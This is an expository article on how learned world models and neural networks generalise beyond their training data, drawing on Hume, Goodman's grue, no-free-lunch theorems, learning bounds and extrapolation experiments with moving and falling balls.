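# Out-of-distribution generalisation of learned world models

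## World models and situations outside their training data

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts the next states or observations of an environment from earlier ones. Some world models also take an action as input, such as a command to a robot arm, and predict how the environment will respond. Engineers train the system on recordings, from which it picks up regularities, rather than programming the laws of motion into it. According to *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the brain holds a small-scale model of reality in which it rehearses events. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning with a program that learned to drive in a car-racing game, using a network trained to predict what would happen next.

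Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is correct prediction in situations that come from a different distribution than the training data. Recordings cover only part of what an environment can do, so for world models, OOD generalisation depends mainly on whether the laws that govern the environment still hold in cases missing from the recordings.

Developers are starting to use world models to train AI agents. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes in real time. The company's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, describes early robotics experiments with the model and the prospect of worlds where AI agents learn new skills. An agent that practises in a generated world can learn that world's mistakes, and recordings are most likely to lack the rare or dangerous cases for which simulation is most useful.

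### State, rendering and prediction

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, give a compact notation for what a world model has to predict. Behind each video frame stands a state, written z: a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that together determine what happens next. The state changes over time according to a law F. If δ is the time between two frames, then

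z(t+1) = z(t) + δF(z(t)).

F gives the rate at which each number in the state changes, and the next state is the old one plus that rate multiplied by the time step. For example, the state of a ball moving in a straight line with no force on it has two entries, position x and velocity v. Its law is F(x, v) = (v, 0), because the position changes at rate v and the velocity does not change. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, a ball at 3 units per second moves 0.3 units per frame.

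This F is an invariant rule, a relation that holds across situations. The same two-entry formula applies whatever the ball's speed, colour or position in the picture.

A video model receives images, not the state z. The rendering function R(z) turns a state into an image, and some information is lost in the process. A single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving, so in their experiments with moving balls, Kang and colleagues give the model three opening frames, which are enough to work out the velocity.

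Training then works by prediction. The network takes the first c frames of a clip, I(1) to I(c), and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss, a number that training tries to make small, is

−log p(I(c+1), …, I(L) | I(1), …, I(c)),

where L is the length of the clip. The loss is low when the network gave high probability to the frames that actually followed. (For a model that outputs one best guess with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise around it, this amounts to the squared difference between the guess and the real frames.) An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal weights, over many thousands of steps, in whatever direction lowers the loss on the training clips.

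The loss formula compares predicted frames with real frames and contains neither z nor F. A network can lower the loss by recovering the state from the images, applying F and drawing the result, but any other computation that produces the same frames on the training clips gives the same loss.

When the environment responds to actions, the law takes the action a as a second input and becomes F(z, a). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines the law both with and without actions. The version with actions is the one that supports planning, because a program can use it to compare the predicted consequences of several actions before carrying one out.

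Many uses need predictions more than one step ahead. A rollout is a long prediction made by feeding a model's own outputs back to it as inputs. For example, the model predicts frame 4, the program appends that frame to the history, and the model predicts frame 5 from the extended history. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes a rollout, which is generated by the model, from a trajectory, which is recorded in the real environment. A small error in frame 4 becomes part of the input for frame 5, so a rollout that starts in a familiar situation can drift into an unfamiliar one. The ball models of Kang and colleagues avoid this problem because they generate all the frames of a short clip together.

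World models come in three main kinds:

- Video generators predict the frames themselves. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, point out that most of them keep no separate record of the state and use the history of frames in its place.
- Latent predictors compress each frame into a shorter list of numbers and predict the next list, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes as typically cheaper to compute and more useful for planning.
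- Learned simulators of one physical system skip the images and work on measured quantities, for example the positions and velocities of a planet and its star.

Some researchers use the term more loosely. Oh calls a model implicit when a large network contains predictive structure but has no separate part that computes the dynamics.

### Training distribution and support

The training distribution is the probability with which each kind of situation appears in the training data. For their clips of a single ball in uniform motion, Kang and colleagues sampled radii between 0.7 and 1.5 and speeds between 1 and 4 evenly from a grid. The support of a distribution is the set of situations to which it gives any probability. Here the support is a rectangle, with radius along one side and speed along the other. A ball of radius 1 at speed 2.37 falls inside this rectangle even if no training clip has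 exactly those values, while a ball at speed 6 falls outside it.

A test distribution can differ from the training distribution without going outside its support. If 90% of training clips showed slow balls and 10% showed fast ones, a test set with those proportions reversed would be out-of-distribution in the loose sense, even if every test speed had occurred in training. The strict sense requires situations outside the support. Training minimises the average loss over the training distribution, which gives rare situations a small weight but excludes those outside the support.

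In a simulator, the experimenter chooses the support of the training distribution and therefore knows it. With recordings of real robots or traffic, nobody knows the support, because a finite dataset cannot show whether a missing situation was impossible or just happened not to be recorded. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for world models used in planning, estimates the support instead. It fits a smooth density to the training samples, finds the level that 99 per cent of those samples exceed, and treats anything below that level as poorly covered. The 99 per cent figure is a convention, and a different choice would move the boundary.

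### Four kinds of new situation

Interpolation is prediction for a case that lies between training cases. In one of the set-ups Kang and colleagues used, the training clips contain speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. A ball at speed 2.5 is then outside the support but between training cases. The old rule still gives the right answer, but a smooth curve drawn through the training cases might too, so success here is weaker evidence for a rule than it first appears.

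Extrapolation is prediction for a case beyond the training cases, such as speed 6 after training on speeds from 1 to 4. The rule that worked in training is also right here if the underlying law extends that far. In a simulator this is guaranteed, since the same few lines of code move every ball. A law observed in nature may hold only over a limited range. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch only up to a point, so a model that applied the proportional rule to an overstretched spring would be wrong.

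Whether a new case lies between the training examples or beyond them depends on the space in which they are measured. A case usually counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points, and as extrapolation otherwise. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition breaks down for data with many dimensions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball: as d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. That is about ten trillion points at d = 100, and a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 dimensions. Measured in pixels, practically every new video is therefore extrapolation, including the ones that models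 predict well.

Despite their result, the distinction is still useful for physics, but it has to refer to the few quantities that generate the video, here radius and speed, rather than to the pixels. For example, a speed of 2.5 lies between 1 and 4 regardless of the number of pixels.

Combinatorial generalisation is correct prediction when familiar elements appear in a combination absent from training. If every small ball in the training clips is slow and every large ball is fast, a small fast ball is a new combination of a familiar size and a familiar speed. Nam and colleagues formalise this using the joint support, which is the set of state and action combinations that occur in training. They define the combinatorial gap as the set of combinations outside the joint support that can be assembled from values that occur somewhere in training.

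One example is Push-T, a task in which an agent on a flat surface has to push a block to a target position. In recordings of expert play, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In a new task, Avoid-T, the agent has to steer around the block instead. The individual positions and movements are all familiar, and the same physical rules still give the right predictions, but the combination "far from the block and moving away" hardly ever occurs in the training data. A model that had only learned "the agent approaches the block" would predict the expert recordings well but fail on Avoid-T. Such gaps are hard to close by collecting more data because there are so many possible combinations. Ten properties with ten possible values each give ten billion.

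In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested these distinctions on networks that estimate properties such as size or position from a still image. To test interpolation, they removed values at regular intervals within each property's range from the training data; for extrapolation, all values above a threshold; and for new combinations, one corner of the space of properties. Accuracy fell sharply on all three tests compared with a random split of the same images. These networks did not predict motion, so the result does not transfer directly to world models, but it suggests that interpolation and new combinations may be hard for them too.

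In the remaining kind of new situation, the law itself changes. A ball dropped near the Earth's surface falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, while on the Moon it falls about 0.8 metres. A model that had learned the terrestrial rule perfectly would give the wrong answer on the Moon, so we could not tell from the error whether it had learned a rule. Only the form of the rule can carry over, because distance still grows with the square of time but the constant is different.

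A model needs some evidence of the new constant to get it right. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) gives a world model a sample of interaction from the new environment, which the model can use to calibrate its predictions. The main experiments train on 135 configurations and test on 15 others, and a separate experiment uses physical parameters outside the training distribution.

Whether a change counts as a new law depends partly on how one defines the state. Kang and colleagues kept gravity constant in all their clips of falling balls, so lunar gravity is a changed law for a model trained on those clips. Had they varied gravity from clip to clip, it would have been another entry in z, alongside radius and speed, and a new value would have required interpolation or extrapolation under a single, more general rule. A fair test of whether a model applies a rule must therefore either hold the law F fixed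 or give the model a way to find out how F has changed.

### A ball at speed 6

The simplest such test uses the ball in uniform motion. The training clips show speeds from 1 to 4, and the test clip shows a ball at speed 6, the top of the range in Kang and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests. Their simulated world is 10 units wide, and each frame lasts 0.1 seconds. If the centre of the ball is at position 1.0 in the first frame, it is at 1.6 in the second and 2.2 in the third. The model receives these three frames and has to continue the video.

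Applying the rule means measuring the velocity, 0.6 units per frame, and keeping it constant. The ball reaches 2.8 in the next frame, 3.4 in the one after, and 8.2 ten frames from the current one.

A model can also generalise case by case, predicting a new case by imitating the most similar training case. If "most similar" means closest in speed, the model copies a clip at speed 4, in which the ball covers 0.4 units per frame. The predicted positions are then 2.6, 3.0 and so on, reaching 6.2 after ten frames. The ball loses a third of its speed as soon as the model starts predicting, although nothing in the scene slows it down. A ball at speed 0.5 would instead suddenly double its speed, matching the slowest clips in the training set.

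A network may not follow either imitation or the law of inertia exactly. An output at speed 5, for example, would match neither prediction. The two predictions are still useful as reference points for a measured result. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, the generated balls often drifted towards speeds from the training set. At speed 2.5, in the middle of a densely filled range, the test can't distinguish imitation from the law of inertia, because the nearest training clip has almost exactly the right speed and both produce the same video.

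## Why data alone cannot fix the rule

The law of inertia and imitation of the nearest clip give different predictions at speed 6, and there are no training clips at that speed to show which is right. More clips at speeds from 1 to 4 would not help, because both fit those almost equally well. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and computer scientists have since proved theorems about what a learner can infer from data.

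### Hume's argument

The philosopher David Hume used colliding billiard balls as an example in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). Someone who had never seen a collision could not work out, from watching one ball roll towards another, what would happen when they met. Both balls might stop, or the moving one might bounce back or fly off to the side. None of these outcomes involves a contradiction, so we need experience to know which one occurs.

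Experience covers only observed cases, so to predict a new collision we have to assume that unobserved cases resemble them. Leah Henderson calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Hume argued that nothing can justify it. Logic cannot rule out that nature will change, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". And if we argue from experience that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, we already assume that the future resembles the past.

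A developer would be making the same kind of circular argument if they expected a video model to handle speed 6 because earlier models handled new speeds in tests. They would be assuming that the untested speed will turn out like the tested ones.

Henderson explains that Hume thought custom or habit, rather than reason, leads us to draw inferences from experience, though Hume did not advise anyone to stop drawing them. Some later philosophers gave up on certainty and tried to show only that the conclusions are probable. In machine learning, a similar approach starts with a probability for each possible rule, but someone has to choose those probabilities before looking at the data.

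### Grue and the moving ball

Even if unobserved cases resemble observed ones, we still need to know in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support both the prediction that the first emerald examined after t will be green and the prediction that it will be grue, which for that emerald means blue.

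We can construct a similar rule for the moving ball. Under the ordinary rule, the ball's speed is constant. Under the alternative, a video model measures the speed in the opening frames, keeps it if it is 4 or less, and otherwise continues the motion at half that speed. Both rules produce the same frames on every training clip, so they have the same loss. In the earlier example of a ball at speed 6, the alternative rule puts the ball at 5.2 after ten frames instead of 8.2.

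The rule "multiply speeds above 4 by k" fits the training clips perfectly for any number k, not only for one half. Whatever the ball does at speed 6, some rule that fits those clips would have predicted it.

Goodman's argument about grue suggests that the halving rule seems artificial only because of the words we use to state it. The rule mentions an arbitrary speed, just as the definition of grue mentions an arbitrary time. Goodman defined "bleen" like grue but with the colours exchanged. Someone who grew up with the words grue and bleen would have to define green as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so green would seem artificial to them.

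The same trick works for the ball. We can define its adjusted speed as its ordinary speed, except that if the opening frames show a speed above 4, the adjusted speed is twice the ordinary speed from the fourth frame onwards. The halving rule then becomes "adjusted speed is constant", while the law of inertia needs an exception for fast balls, whose adjusted speed doubles.

Goodman's own solution was that we prefer "entrenched" words, those with a long record of use in earlier predictions. This may describe what people do, but it helps little with a neural network that starts from random weights and has no such record.

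Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, objects that green and grue are symmetrical only in contrived circumstances. Ordinarily, we know other facts that distinguish them, and a good account of induction can use these. For the ball, such facts might come from clips of other objects moving at constant speeds above 4. A training set of only single balls at speeds from 1 to 4 has no such clips, so it resembles the impoverished world in which Norton accepts that the symmetry can hold.

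Broader data can therefore count against many strange rules, but not all, because a rule can always include an exception just outside the dataset. Norton regards this part of the problem as old and quotes William Stanley Jevons, who warned in 1874 that a law that has never failed up to a certain point "may then suddenly break down".

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert gave the problem a mathematical form in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), which compares algorithms by their off-training-set error, the error on cases missing from the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower error on as many possible target functions (true relations between inputs and outputs) as B does. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

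*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A function labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. Suppose we have tried six kinds and none was tasty. Then four of the 256 functions still fit, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. The table shows how many of the two untried kinds we would label correctly with two different predictions.

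| True labels of the two untried kinds | We predict "not tasty, not tasty" | We predict "not tasty, tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 2 | 1 |
| not tasty, tasty | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both predictions, and the two that the table leaves out, are half right on average. If all four functions are equally likely, we can learn nothing about the other two bowls from six bad bowls in a row. The count would be the same for eight kinds of video clip, labelled by whether the ball keeps its speed instead of whether the bowl is tasty.

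The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between models. Developers often use cross-validation, testing several candidates on data held back from training and picking the most accurate. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible target functions, this does no better than picking the candidate with the worst score.

Wolpert concluded in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a neural network to data and trusts it on new cases is relying on an assumption about the physical universe.

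### Inductive bias

The theorem's average gives every function the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling of the untried bowls is equally likely whatever we have tasted, we can learn nothing about them by tasting others. They think Wolpert must justify the equal weights and has not done so.

Wolpert had written a year earlier that he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not claim that they describe the world. He shows that an algorithm's expected performance is a sum over all possible functions f:

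expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f),

where P(f) is the probability that f is the true function. An algorithm does well if it performs well on the probable functions. It is therefore not enough to point out that the real world has structure, because an uneven P(f) could favour either of two algorithms. One has to argue that the structure suits the algorithm in question.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker version of the theorem that needs no weights. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm must therefore have an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. In a neural network, this bias comes partly from the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

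They conclude that we should justify learning algorithms relative to stated assumptions. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions, and theorists can show that such an algorithm uses the data well if those assumptions hold. On this view, machine learning needs only local assumptions that suit each application, not a general principle that the world is easy to learn. For example, an engineer might build a world model in which one law applies at all speeds, an assumption that physics would support rather than the training clips.

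In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real datasets from very different fields share a kind of simplicity, and that neural networks also tend towards simple solutions. If so, one type of network can do well on many problems without a separate set of assumptions for each.

### Simplicity priors

Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of data x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. At most one in 512 sequences of a given length has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself. Real data usually compress much further, so they consider equal weights a poor description of the world.

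Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for simplicity into a method of prediction in 1964. In Solomonoff induction, each rule starts with a probability that roughly halves for every extra bit in its program. Suppose the clause "and halves above 4" adds 20 bits. The halving rule then starts with about a millionth of the probability of the law of inertia. Bayes' rule gives the ratio after seeing the clips:

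P(inertia | clips) / P(halving | clips) = [P(clips | inertia) / P(clips | halving)] × [P(inertia) / P(halving)].

Both rules predict the training clips equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1. Inertia stays about a million times more probable with ten clips or ten million. The preference comes entirely from the starting probabilities, which statisticians call the prior.

Program length depends on the language, however. In a language that has adjusted speed as a basic quantity, the halving rule is shorter. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. The constant hardly matters for a large video file, but a translator can easily be longer than 20 bits, so changing the language can reverse the order of two short rules. Wolpert makes the related objection that attempts to refute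 his theorem with this kind of complexity simply assume a particular prior. K(x) is also hard to use in practice, because no program can compute it for every x.

Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complex. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, produced simple repeating sequences more often than complicated ones. Networks designed for images also did well on unrelated tables of data, such as records of airline delays.

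These results are good evidence that networks have a general bias towards simplicity. They do not show whether "speed is constant" would be simpler for a video model than "speeds lie between 1 and 4", which is also a short description of the training clips.

### What learning theory guarantees

Despite the no-free-lunch theorem, learning theory does provide guarantees for new cases from the training distribution. One bound that Goldblum and colleagues use has the form

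R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

Here h is the trained model, R̂(h) is its error rate on the n training examples, and R(h) is its expected error rate on new examples from the same distribution. K(h) is the length of the model's description in bits, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For example, if a model has a description of 10,000 bits and is trained on a million independent clips, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new clips is at most 5.9 percentage points higher than on the training clips.

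R(h) is an average over the training distribution, in which a ball at speed 6 has probability zero. Mistakes at speed 6 therefore add nothing to R(h). The law of inertia and the halving rule both have R(h) = 0, and the bound holds for both.

A different theorem covers a change of distribution. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, call the training distribution the source and the distribution where the model has to work the target. For yes-or-no predictions, and leaving out corrections for limited sample sizes, their domain adaptation bound is

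target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

- The source error is the model's error rate on the training distribution. Developers can estimate it from held-out data.
- The term ½d measures how much the change of distribution could matter. Take two models that the learner could have chosen, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of models, is ½d. Estimating it requires inputs from the target, but not the correct answers.
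- The term λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single available model achieves. It is small if one model can do well on both distributions. Estimating it requires correct answers from the target.

Suppose the question is whether the ball keeps its speed, with source speeds from 1 to 4 and target speeds above 4. Under the law of inertia the answer is always yes, while under the halving rule it is yes up to 4 and no above it. The two rules give the same answer at every source speed and different answers at every target speed, so ½d = 1. The bound then allows a target error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A learner that could not represent the halving rule, or anything like it, would have a smaller d. A strong inductive bias can therefore give a useful guarantee, provided λ stays small.

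A change in gravity can make λ large. Suppose a model receives only the height from which a ball is dropped, always between 1 and 4 metres, and has to predict whether the ball will reach the ground within a second. On Earth the answer is always yes, because a ball falls 4.9 metres in that time. On the Moon it falls only 0.8 metres, so the answer is always no. If the heights have the same distribution in both places, d = 0. But every right answer on Earth is wrong on the Moon, so any model's error rates in the two places add up to 1, and λ = 1. No amount of data from Earth would reveal this. One has to assume that λ is small to use the bound without answers from the target, which is a statistical version of the assumption that Hume questioned.

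### Equally accurate models that disagree

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the problem also arises in ordinary practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones.

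Another of their examples is a standard epidemic model, which, like a world model, predicts how a state changes over time. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which an infected person infects others at the start and the average duration D of an infection in days. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so the early case numbers determine only this difference.

For example, β = 0.25 with D = 10 and β = 0.65 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.15 per day, so the two early curves are practically identical. But the longer infection peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the shorter one with about 3%.

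Two world models trained on the same data, with the same test score, could therefore make different predictions at speed 6. Developers can use such disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement is less informative, because models that share data and architecture could all make the same mistake.

### Newton's mechanics at high speed

Physicists have had the same problem. In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In special relativity, its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres per second, the two values differ by less than one part in a hundred million. At 1% of the speed of light, the Newtonian value is about 0.0075% too low. At 80%, the relativistic value is about 2.1 times the Newtonian one.

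Unlike the halving rule, relativity differs from the older theory at every speed, so precise enough measurements of slow bodies could in principle have told the two apart. But both formulas would have fitted the measurements available in Newton's time, and a preference for simplicity would probably have favoured the wrong one, ½mv². Einstein found the better theory partly by thinking about light and electromagnetism, which fits Norton's point that we can use facts from elsewhere to choose between rules.

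A wrong answer far outside the training data does not prove that a world model has learned no rule. It may have learned a rule that fits all its data and fails elsewhere. Newton's laws, for example, give wrong answers at 80% of light speed, but this does not show that Newton had only memorised the motions of the planets.

A fairer test is whether the model predicts what a competent physicist would predict from the same evidence. Given clips at speeds from 1 to 4, a physicist would expect a ball at speed 6 to keep its speed, although the clips do not prove it. But the physicist has also seen many other moving objects, while a network trained only on these clips has not. When the models of Kang and colleagues drifted back towards familiar speeds, they failed to apply the simulator's law, but we cannot tell from that result alone how much of the failure came from the models' inductive bias and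 how much from their narrow training data.

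## What neural networks do outside the range of their data

Many functions fit the same training data, and a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. For simple networks, theorists can work out how this bias shapes the learned function beyond the last data point.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network that passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed function called the activation. A widely used activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With a single input x and one layer of n units, the network computes

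f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over the units. Each term is flat on one side of the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and a sloping straight line on the other. The graph of f is therefore a chain of straight pieces with at most n bends.

Training moves the bends to where they reduce the error. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve x² between −3 and 3 with networks of 12 units. When the number of data points increased from 5 to 150, the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 because the bends were better placed. A bend beyond the last data point cannot reduce the training error, so the last straight piece tends to continue.

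A network with finitely many units must have a last bend, but it could be far from the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result for extremely wide two-layer ReLU networks trained in very small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and at distance t it differs from that constant by an amount at most proportional to 1/t. When they tested ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions just outside the training range.

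A ReLU network can extend a rule indefinitely only if the rule is close to linear along each direction from the origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that if the rule is linear and the training distribution covers every such direction, the network converges to the correct rule everywhere as the number of examples grows. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the training data kept one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign.

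The law of inertia meets the first condition if the network receives the ball's state, because the new position after a time step δ is x + δv, which is linear in position x and velocity v. Speeds from 1 to 4 in a single direction of travel do not meet the second condition, but velocities from −4 to 4, combined with positions on both sides of zero, would. A video model has a harder task because the next image is not a linear function of the pixels in the previous images.

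Rocha and colleagues call the two requirements representability, which means the network must be able to express the rule exactly, and observability, which means the data must be enough to identify the rule. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that cover only three of them contain no information about where the other bends are.

### A falling body

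Suppose a ReLU network learns how far a body falls from examples lasting between 0 and 2 seconds. The law is d = ½gt², with g = 9.8 metres per second squared. At 2 seconds, the body has fallen 19.6 metres and is moving at 19.6 metres per second. If the network continues in a straight line with that slope, its prediction for 4 seconds is

19.6 + 2 × 19.6 = 58.8 metres.

The true distance is 78.4 metres. The shortfall is ½g(t − 2)², so at 10 seconds the prediction is 314 metres below the true distance of 490 metres. More examples between 0 and 2 seconds would give a more accurate slope at the edge of the data, but the prediction beyond 2 seconds would still be a straight line.

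Taking logarithms of both sides of the law gives

log d = log(g/2) + 2 log t.

This is a straight line with slope 2. If the same network receives log t as its input and learns to output log d, it can extend the law beyond 2 seconds. Small errors do little harm: with a slope of 1.98 instead of 2, the prediction for 4 seconds is 77.3 metres. The coverage condition holds too, because times just above 0 have negative logarithms and times above 1 second have positive ones. (Measuring distance in units of 4.9 metres removes the constant log(g/2), which the theorem does not include.)

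Taking logarithms adds no information about falling bodies, but it changes which rules are straight lines, and therefore which rules the network can extend beyond its data. A representation that suits one law can be wrong for another. With air resistance, a falling body approaches a constant speed, after which distance grows in proportion to time. A network that had learned a slope of 2 from the logarithms of the early part of such a fall would predict far too great a distance later, whereas the untransformed times and distances suit the late part well.

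A world model can also make the problem linear by predicting one short step at a time. If the state is the distance fallen x and the speed v, the next state is (x + δv + ½gδ², v + gδ). Both entries depend linearly on x and v, although the distance curves upwards over time. A rollout of accurate steps therefore reproduces the curve. The training data would have to include bodies thrown up and down from various heights, because the distance determines the speed for bodies dropped from rest.

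*Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a video model that converts each frame into a set of coordinates. A fixed calculation updates their positions and velocities, and the network predicts only how the acceleration changes. Averaged over five tasks with moving balls, the position error was 0.044 within the training ranges and 0.057 outside them. For a standard video model, the error rose from 0.069 to 0.369. Replacing the coordinates with ordinary image features raised the new model's error outside the training ranges to 0.151, and removing the fixed calculation raised it to 0.273.

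### Algorithmic alignment

For more complicated tasks, a change of variables is rarely enough. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies networks made of several modules on tasks that an algorithm can solve step by step. A network is algorithmically aligned with an algorithm if each module can easily learn one step and the modules together carry out the whole algorithm. The paper measures alignment by multiplying the number of modules by the number of training examples that the hardest step requires. A lower number means better alignment.

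One example is finding the shortest route between places on a map. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance to each place u from the distances to its neighbours v:

distance(u) = min over v of [distance(v) + length of the road from v to u].

A graph neural network has a similar structure. It stores a list of numbers for each place, applies the same small MLP to every pair of neighbours and combines the results. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the MLP only has to learn an addition, whereas a single large MLP for the whole map would have to learn the entire procedure.

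This explains why some networks need fewer examples, but extrapolation has a further requirement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proposed that each module should have to learn only a linear function, with the architecture or the inputs supplying the rest. Their experiments supported this: networks that took the minimum of the results found shortest routes on larger maps and with unfamiliar road lengths, while networks that added the results up did poorly. The choice between minimum and sum mattered much less within the training range.

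Gravity also acts through pairs. The acceleration of body u is

a(u) = C Σ m(v) · (x(v) − x(u)) / |x(v) − x(u)|³,

where C is a constant, m is mass, x is position and the sum runs over all other bodies v. A graph network that applies one MLP to each pair and adds the results can accept ten bodies after training on three. The number of pairs rises from 3 to 45, but the same rule applies to each, so the network needs no new weights. An ordinary MLP with a fixed list of inputs has no place for a fourth body.

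The MLP still has to compute the right result for each pair. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues supplied masses, positions and velocities, it had to learn the inverse-square law itself, and the network extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Extrapolation improved when they supplied the term inside the sum as an input for each pair, which left only linear steps to learn. But this term contains most of the law of gravity, so the experiment is not evidence that a network would find such a representation by itself. Other ways of building physics into a network, such as conservation laws and symmetries, also leave open whether a network would find that structure by itself.

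### Transformers

Many video models are transformers, in which attention passes information between positions in a sequence and small MLPs process each position. These MLPs often use a smoother activation than ReLU, such as GELU, but this makes little difference far from the data. When Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network on x² between −3 and 3, its predictions again grew roughly in a straight line outside that range. At x = 200 the output was about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

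Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in extremely wide networks a single such layer keeps the expected output within fixed bounds, however extreme the input. In small tests, networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with it soon levelled off. This stability can prevent dangerous outputs, but it does not make predictions correct. A prediction for the falling body that levelled off at 2 seconds would stay at 19.6 metres, which is worse than the straight-line prediction.

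Networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant output as their inputs become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks, including transformers, and found that this constant was usually close to the one that would give the lowest training loss. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants stored in the network dominated the result. For a network that estimates speed and has trained evenly on speeds from 1 to 4, the best constant under squared error is 2.5, whereas imitating the nearest clip would give 4 for speeds above 4.

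Experiments with complete transformers have had mixed results. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) used the logistic map, a simple rule that can produce very complicated behaviour:

x(t+1) = r · x(t) · (1 − x(t)).

In the logistic map, x settles on a single value when r is between 2 and 3. As r increases above 3, x cycles through two values, then four, then eight, and eventually becomes chaotic. Small transformers trained only on r between 2 and 3 reproduced this doubling up to a cycle of 128 values. They also matched the ratio between the lengths of successive intervals of r, measured from one doubling to the next, to within 0.0005.

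The rule was easy to extend, however. For any fixed x, the next value is proportional to r, and the training data included starting values of x throughout the range from 0 to 1. The transformer only had to continue a straight line in r, then apply the rule repeatedly to produce the rest of the sequence. It probably also helped that its MLPs could multiply two internal quantities and that it had no layer normalisation. The paper's other systems, including a model of convection with chaotic motion, also have equations that are linear in the parameters being varied.

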